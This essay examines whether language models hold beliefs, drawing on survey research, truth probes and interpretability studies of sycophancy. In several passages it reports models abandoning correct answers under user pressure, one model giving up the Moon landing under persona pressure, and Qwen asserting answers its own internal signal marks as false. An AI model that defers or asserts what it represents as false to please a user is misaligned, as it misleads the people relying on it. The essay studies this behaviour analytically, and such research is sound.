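Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from questionnaires that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. To pass, a model had to keep its stance when they paraphrased the statement or swapped the answer labels, and reverse it when they negated the statement or replaced it with its opposite. It also had to favour one side clearly over 30 runs. The larger models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5, consistently supported the welfare state and a liberal society, but also law and order, and had no consistent position on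 migration. The researchers conclude that these models had political biases but no consistent worldview overall.

Part of that conclusion depends on how political parties bundle their policies. Someone who wants both generous welfare and strict policing may have a coherent outlook that no party represents. The condition is more convincing within a single issue. In the ventilator case, a researcher could ask about dialysis machines, intensive care beds and scarce drugs, and check whether the model gives the same weight to the fact that treatment has begun. Neither condition tests resistance to argument, so a model could meet both and still reverse itself as soon as a user disagreed.

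### People also change their answers

If unstable answers proved a lack of belief, many people would have few political beliefs. The political scientist Philip Converse drew something close to this conclusion in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He compared the same Americans' answers to the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected by chance. On one question, about the government's role in housing and electric power, answers four years apart were about as closely related as answers two years apart. The four-year relationship should have been weaker if people had gradually changed their minds. Converse inferred that a minority held firm opinions and the rest answered more or less at random.

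John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued instead, in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), that most people hold many considerations about an issue, some of them conflicting, and answer from whichever come to mind at that moment. In their interviews, people often mentioned considerations on both sides, and those who did gave less stable answers. On this explanation, an unstable answer may come from someone who has too many relevant thoughts to settle on one opinion.

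This resembles what happens when a user mentions lives saved. The model may have learned a great deal about both standards, and the user's sentence makes one of them more prominent. The similarity doesn't show that models hold considerations the way people do, but it shows how a verdict could change while something underlying it stays stable.

Experts are also subject to order effects, but few people would conclude from this that moral philosophers have no moral beliefs. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's, and that it also affected which general principles the philosophers went on to endorse. In a 2015 study, the effects persisted even when the researchers encouraged philosophers to reflect before answering.

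For a small direct comparison, Ceron and colleagues gave six students 50 statements from the study, along with altered versions. The table shows how far answers to the altered versions agreed with answers to the originals. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and answers to negated and opposite statements should score close to −1.

| Respondent | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
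| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |

The students were clearly more consistent than these old models on negated and opposite statements, but they were far from perfect.

Instability alone therefore does not show that a model lacks a belief, though it can be evidence. Converse's respondents changed their answers without anybody arguing with them, whereas some models give very steady verdicts until a user responds, then change them easily. We need to check whether the changes follow a pattern that a belief, or a set of competing considerations, would explain.

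### A friendly persona and the Moon landing

A supplement to *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* describes a case that seems to support the role-play explanation. In its default state, GPT-5.2 had kept to all five tested facts over 65 turns of pressure. The researchers then gave it a "friendly" personality in its standing instructions and challenged it on whether the Apollo astronauts landed on the Moon. After long pressure, including philosophical arguments and personal attacks, GPT-5.2 withdrew its claim that they had. It said that it could not verify that its training was reliable without circular reasoning, so it had no justified degree of confidence in the landing, and that it would say 50% if it had to give a number.

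*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* infers in its supplement that GPT-5.2's earlier resistance did not reflect a stable view of the world, because people with core beliefs usually keep them when their outward personality changes. One topic and a single quoted transcript are too little evidence for that conclusion. GPT-5.2 suspended judgement and never said the landing was fake. In a later version of the paper's main text, every model gave way on some path, so the persona may not have been necessary. To measure its effect, the researchers would need to run the same script many times with and without the persona.

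The case also fits the other accounts. Schwitzgebel allows that circumstances can mask a disposition without removing it, as when an actor prepares to play someone who loves plaid dungarees. A researcher could test for this by asking the friendly GPT-5.2, in the same conversation, who first walked on the Moon or how the Apollo rock samples reached Earth. If it answered as usual, it would still be treating the landing as real while professing doubt about it. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish a model's credence from what it says about its own certainty, so the stated 50% need not be its credence.

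People can do something similar. David Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that his sceptical doubts seemed strained and ridiculous after he had dined and played backgammon with his friends. He had been unable to answer those doubts in his study, but he returned to his earlier beliefs anyway.

People often admit that they can't answer a sceptical argument but keep the belief anyway. According to the main text, however, no model did this at the point where it gave up its verdict. The researchers did not test people with the same script, so they can't say how many would have responded this way.

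It is easier to defend keeping a belief against an unanswered argument when the belief is about a checkable fact, like the Moon landing, than when it is about a contested claim. In the ventilator case, a suitable reply might be, "I can't fully answer that, but I still think the first patient's claim matters more." A model that sometimes gave this reply to clever but flawed arguments, and changed its verdict for sound ones, would behave much like a person with a moral belief.

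### Firm beliefs on some topics and none on others

These tests don't have to produce one answer for a whole model. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel describes "in-between" cases, where it is not quite right to say either that a person has a belief or that they lack it. Models are likely to produce many such cases, because their verdicts are much steadier on some topics than on others. The larger models that Ceron and colleagues tested came close to having a view on welfare but had none on migration.

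At a minimum, a model that believes its verdicts should defend the ones it is more confident in at least as often as the others. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* calls a model belief-consistent if, on average, it does not defer more often when its confidence is higher. A model can meet this condition whether it defers often or rarely. The condition suits contested claims because checking it doesn't require knowing which answers are right. The models that Guo and colleagues tested roughly met it, but the questions had answer keys.

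Looking inside a model may help with some of the in-between cases, but whether to say it believes something also depends on why somebody is asking. Schwitzgebel recommends attributing belief\* whenever doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand. Suppose a hospital manager wants to know what a model will tell the next doctor who asks, without giving an opinion, whether the hospital may move the ventilator. If the model answers "no" in nearly every fresh session, she can reasonably say that it thinks the hospital may not. If she wants to know what the model will tell a doctor who argues for moving the ventilator, the same description could mislead her.

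## What happens inside the model when the verdict changes

A model that gives in to a persistent user may still represent its original answer as true, much as a person can give in to a colleague without changing her mind. Researchers hoped that the model's internal activity would show whether this happens. If a model has switched from "no" to "yes" but still represents "no" as true, only its output has changed. If the representation has changed too, the model may still be deferring to the user, because a user's bare opinion might also change the representation.

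### How a truth probe works

As a model reads text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. A truth probe is a simple classifier that estimates from a hidden state whether a statement is true. To build one, a researcher collects statements that are clearly true or clearly false, runs them through the model, and records the hidden state at one layer, usually at each statement's last token. She then looks for the weights *w* and the offset *b* that make

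P(true) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

match the labels as closely as possible. Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* · *h* multiplies each of its numbers by a weight and adds up the results, and σ turns the total into a probability. A total of 2 gives 88%, and a total of −2 gives 12%. If the probe also sorts statements that she left out of the training, she can apply it to the same statements in a new context.

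The weights pick out a direction in the space of hidden states. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, concluded that large enough models represent the truth of factual statements along such a direction. A year earlier, Burns and colleagues had proposed a way to find one without labels, called Contrast-Consistent Search. It gives each question both possible answers and looks for a probe whose probabilities for the two, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, make this sum small:

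(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises a probe that gives both answers a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 get a penalty of 0.01, while two probabilities of 0.5 get 0.25.

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that probes of both kinds failed to generalise in basic ways, for example to negated statements. They also argued that properties other than truth would satisfy the conditions set by Burns and colleagues. If most people believe a claim, most people don't believe its negation, so a probe for popular opinion could score just as well. They concluded that these methods were unlikely to measure beliefs in models, but did not conclude that models have none.

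### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked a probe's readings through whole conversations, mainly with Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. They used yes-or-no questions, with equal numbers of each answer, and removed any with ambiguous answers. Some questions were about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and others were about the topic of the conversation. They added each question to the conversation with "Yes" and then with "No" as the reply, and recorded the hidden state as Gemma processed that word, so they could score both answers, including the one Gemma would not have given.

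They summarised the scores with a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(*q*, *a*⁺) − φ(*q*, *a*⁻)]

where φ is the probe's score before σ, *a*⁺ is the correct answer to question *q* and *a*⁻ is the incorrect one. Suppose the correct and incorrect answers score 2 and −1 on one question, and 1.5 and 0.5 on another. The margin is 3 + 1 = 4. If a conversation changes the first pair of scores to −1 and 2 and leaves the second pair alone, the margin becomes −3 + 1 = −2. A negative margin means that the probe favours incorrect answers overall, though in this example it still ranks one of the two questions correctly.

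The researchers trained a probe on questions with no earlier conversation. They then told Gemma that it was opposite day and showed it two examples of reversed answers. On factual questions that the probe had not seen, the margin turned negative. The probe had probably been reading which answer the situation called for, which is normally the true one, so the change is not evidence that Gemma had come to believe, for example, that sound travels through a vacuum. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) makes the general point that if a probe is trained only where the true answer is also the expected one, we cannot tell which of the two it reads.

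Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day conversations to the training data for their later experiments, but still labeled answers according to the real facts. The new probe had to rank true answers higher in both settings.

### Conversations that reverse the probe

The improved probe still reversed in two longer conversations. One was a published exchange about whether the model was conscious. The other was written by a language model, and in it the assistant described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. Lampinen and colleagues replayed both to Gemma as though it had written the assistant's turns. The margin stayed positive on general facts but became negative on questions about the conversation's topic. Gemma's own answers changed similarly (see the table of correct answers).

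| Questions | No earlier conversation | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The margin changed in much the same way when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, so the reversal did not depend on a script written by someone else.

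One of the consciousness questions was "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), and the researchers treated "no" as the factual answer. Informed people disagree about whether models have experiences, so the negative margin shows that Gemma's representation moved, but not that it moved from truth to falsehood. The chakras questions had clearer answers, and Gemma got all of them wrong.

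In a third script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was speaking for. A change of role could also partly undo an earlier shift. At the end of the chakras conversation, the user asked for a review of the earlier replies, and the scripted assistant criticised them. The margin moved considerably back toward the correct answers but did not become positive.

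Stories had much weaker effects. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the margin, and one about a language model that becomes conscious changed it somewhat more. Model size also mattered. The 12B version of Gemma showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4B version changed little, perhaps because it makes less use of long contexts.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret these results as role play, in the sense used by Shanahan (a co-author) and others. The model's representations would then adapt to the part it is playing while its knowledge stays the same. The argument between two copies is the best evidence for this interpretation, since a sincere change of belief would not normally reverse with every turn. But the interpretation leaves open whether Gemma's first answer was still represented along some direction that the probe missed.

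The experiments also covered only a few conversations, and because the researchers read the hidden state after the answer, they could not show that the representation caused Gemma's replies. In a separate test, they pushed hidden states along a direction that made Gemma answer "yes" more often when there was no earlier conversation. The same push still made "yes" more common after the consciousness conversation, but it made "no" more common after the chakras conversation. Researchers therefore can't assume that a direction keeps its meaning as a conversation develops.

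### Roles and replies that the probe does not follow

Playing a role does not always reverse a truth probe's scores. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin. Given only a standing instruction, the model identified itself as the character every time. The researchers then compared false statements the character would have believed, such as that an aether transmits light, with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. The probe scored the first kind somewhat higher relative to the second, but the shift was too small to move them into the range of true statements.

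The two studies' results may differ because the instruction to play Darwin, like a request for a story, makes the pretence explicit, whereas the chakras conversation draws the model in without an explicit role. Another possible reason is that the physics of light is better established than anything about a model's inner life. The statement's position probably matters less. Sturgeon and colleagues placed it in the user's turn but got similar results when they placed it in the assistant's.

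They also checked whether probe scores were related to behaviour. They trained Llama to answer in character, had it assert one of the character's beliefs, and asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Llama defended false beliefs 14.2% of the time and true ones 64.9%. It was more likely to defend false beliefs with higher probe scores, although the correlation was only 0.21. A probe for moral verdicts would need to pass a similar test before we could learn much from its scores about how a model will respond to pressure.

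A probe may also track whichever answer a model keeps, right or wrong. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe on Qwen2.5 7B's first answers to trivia questions and then applied the same probe after the user had replied. When the user asked again and Qwen repeated a wrong answer, the probe's score rose on 79 of 80 questions, even though the answer was no truer than before. Its scores also rose when Qwen switched to the right answer. Llama 3 8B showed some of the same pattern, but on four other models the result did not hold for new questions. At least in Qwen, then, a rising score could simply mean that the model was sticking to its answer.

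Another of Tran's measures suggests that Qwen sometimes gave in to users by stating answers that it would have marked as false. After a user rejected a correct answer and proposed a false one, Tran had Qwen judge whether its current answer was true. In conversations where Qwen had switched, the probability of "true" was on average 0.85 lower than it had been for the original answer. Over all conversations with this kind of challenge, including those where Qwen held firm, the average drop was only 0.26, so contradiction alone is unlikely to explain the larger drop.

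### Where a user's opinion takes effect

Lampinen and colleagues measured representations of answers already in the text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, examined the layers that lead up to an answer. They gave seven small open models multiple-choice questions, with and without a line from the user such as "I believe the right answer is B". The suggested answer was always wrong, but the models chose it in 63.7% of cases on average.

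To see when this preference appeared, the researchers used the logit lens. This technique takes the hidden state at an intermediate layer and converts it into scores for the next token, as if the model had stopped there. They rescaled the scores *l* of the four options so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1:

DS(*x*) = (*l*ₓ − *l*ₘᵢₙ) / (*l*ₘₐₓ − *l*ₘᵢₙ)

For example, with scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0, the second option gets 0.5. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, neither the correct option nor the user's stood out in the first ten layers. Between about layers 16 and 19, the user's option pulled ahead if the prompt contained an opinion, and the correct option pulled ahead otherwise.

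Wang and colleagues describe the opinion as overriding what the model has learned. Their scores suggest a slightly different account. When the prompt included an opinion, the model never formed a strong preference for the correct answer, so there was no earlier decision to override.

Researchers tested causation by copying hidden states between runs. Putting the state from a run without an opinion into a run with one reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. How much these results reveal depends on which layer was swapped. Their paper places the largest difference between the two runs around layer 23 in one passage and at layer 32 in another, and it names layer 32 as the site of the swap. Layer 32 is the last layer, and its state determines the answer almost directly, so swapping it would change the answer regardless of where in the model the opinion first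 had an effect.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, located the effect more precisely in the same model. They also copied states from runs without an opinion, but added a control with no opinion in which the correct answer had a different letter. In the control, copying states from before layer 17 made almost no difference. In runs with an opinion, copying began to restore the correct answer from around layer 12. Information about the opinion had therefore reached the end of the prompt several layers before the model retrieved an answer, and it then influenced which answer the model retrieved.

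A few attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, carried most of the information about the user's opinion. Switching them off removed much of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on ordinary questions. The model must still have had the correct answer available, since it could retrieve it with these heads off. In two other small models, information about the opinion was spread over more heads.

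Most of the same heads were involved when the user stated an opinion only after the model had answered correctly, a case closer to a reversed verdict. "Are you sure?", which names no alternative, acted through different heads that suppressed the model's original answer. The two kinds of pressure may therefore need separate remedies. Future work could also test whether the opinion heads carry claims from a textbook, because the pruning experiment by Shapira and colleagues weakened responses to both users and credible sources.

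In both the work on opinions and the work on conversations, researchers found no model that first reached the true answer and then gave a different one. The results are otherwise hard to compare, because a single sentence of opinion was enough to redirect an 8B model, while the reversals in Gemma followed long or dramatic conversations and almost disappeared in the 4B version. The Gemma probes also measured how a finished answer was represented, which may not match the process that produced it.

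In models that reason before answering, the shift can build up over several sentences. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used the hidden state at the end of each sentence to predict

log [P(correct answer) / P(user's answer)]

The predictions explained 74% of the variation in an 8B model and 48% in a 1.5B model, so the hidden states contained information about how far each model leaned as well as which way.

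### Framing and moral judgement

Framing is hard to study inside a model because changing the framing also changes the words. Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, wrote 653 messages from people in mild distress, each in six framings, for seven small models. They trained probes on five framings to predict whether the model would read more into the message than it stated, and tested them on the sixth. The probes scored 0.73 to 0.83, where chance is 0.5, but a classifier given only the words of the prompt scored 0.89 to 0.94.

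Bedoui and colleagues infer that part of the internal signal goes beyond vocabulary, because the probes worked on a framing they were not trained on. Confirming this would require showing that the word classifier fails on the same test. Some of the framings were also not neutral. One turned a first-person message into a clinical note that begins "Patient reports", and another added a worry about relationships and daily life, so a model could reasonably respond differently to them.

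In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran 54 moral prompts through the model and read automatically generated descriptions of its most active neurons. Only about 5% of the descriptions concerned ethics, though these ranked near the top on trolley problems. The leading descriptions also included words from the setting, such as those for the switching mechanism. They suggest that a prompt's surface vocabulary may select the features that lead the model to its answer. They ran no interventions to test this, so the neurons that respond to such words may have no influence on the answer.

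Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, intervened on 14 open models to test whether they use separate machinery for moral judgement or judge a theft in the same way as a rude remark. Their prompts came in pairs, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" and the same phrase with "Mocking" instead of "Comforting". They ran the worse version, replaced one attention head's output with its output from the better version, and measured how far the next-word prediction shifted from "wrong" toward "right" and similar words. In each model, they picked out ten heads with large effects on moral pairs.

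These heads accounted for the same share of the total effect in moral pairs as in pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence (a ratio of 1.00, with an interval of 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word "morally", the ratio was 0.90. On 400 scenarios from an established ethics test, removing the ten heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

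The models still represented which kind of norm was involved. In seven of the eight models tested, removing that information weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11%, and other verdicts less or not at all. But many of the features that had seemed to detect morality mostly responded to the word "morally".

Using the same components for moral and other judgements does not show that a model lacks moral beliefs. Psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgement, but few would say that whether people have moral beliefs depends on the answer. The result is a reason to be careful with labels, since a component that a researcher calls "moral" may respond to approval in general or to a single word. Liga and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least four of five annotators agreed which version was better, so they did not test how models handle contested cases.

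### Claims without a true label

Training a truth probe requires statements labeled true or false, and there is no agreed label for the claim that the hospital may move the ventilator. A researcher could train the probe on facts and apply it to this claim, but a high score might mean only that the claim sounds like familiar true statements or that people often assert it. Lampinen and colleagues found an "ethics" direction that reversed on opposite day, but they trained that probe without the opposite-day control, so it may have been detecting the expected answer.

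The researcher could instead use the model's own verdicts in fresh sessions as labels. The probe would then learn to detect which verdict the model gives, so we would expect its score to change when the verdict does. The method of Burns and colleagues uses no labels, but any consistent moral outlook would satisfy its conditions, including one the model attributes to somebody else. In the experiments on Gemma, the method also often did worse than chance after a long conversation, even on general facts.

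Comparing two named answers is more promising. The ratio in *Sycophantic Anchors* would work just as well with the model's first verdict in place of the correct answer. A researcher could then track the ratio through each sentence of the model's reasoning and see whether it shifts toward "yes" at a sentence about the number of lives saved or at one about what the user wants. This would show when the shift happened, but the reason written at that point might not have influenced it.

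Claims about the ventilator can be labeled true or false if they state their standard. For example, the claim that the hospital may move the machine *by the standard of expected lives saved* follows arithmetically from the two patients' chances, and swapping the chances makes it false. A researcher could check that a probe works on many such claims, then use it to score the plain claim that the hospital may move the machine, before and after the user proposes the standard. If the model's "yes" was only relative to that standard, the score should stay about the same. If the score rises, the model has either adopted the standard or deferred to the user. To find out which, the researcher would have to vary the user's wishes separately from the standard.
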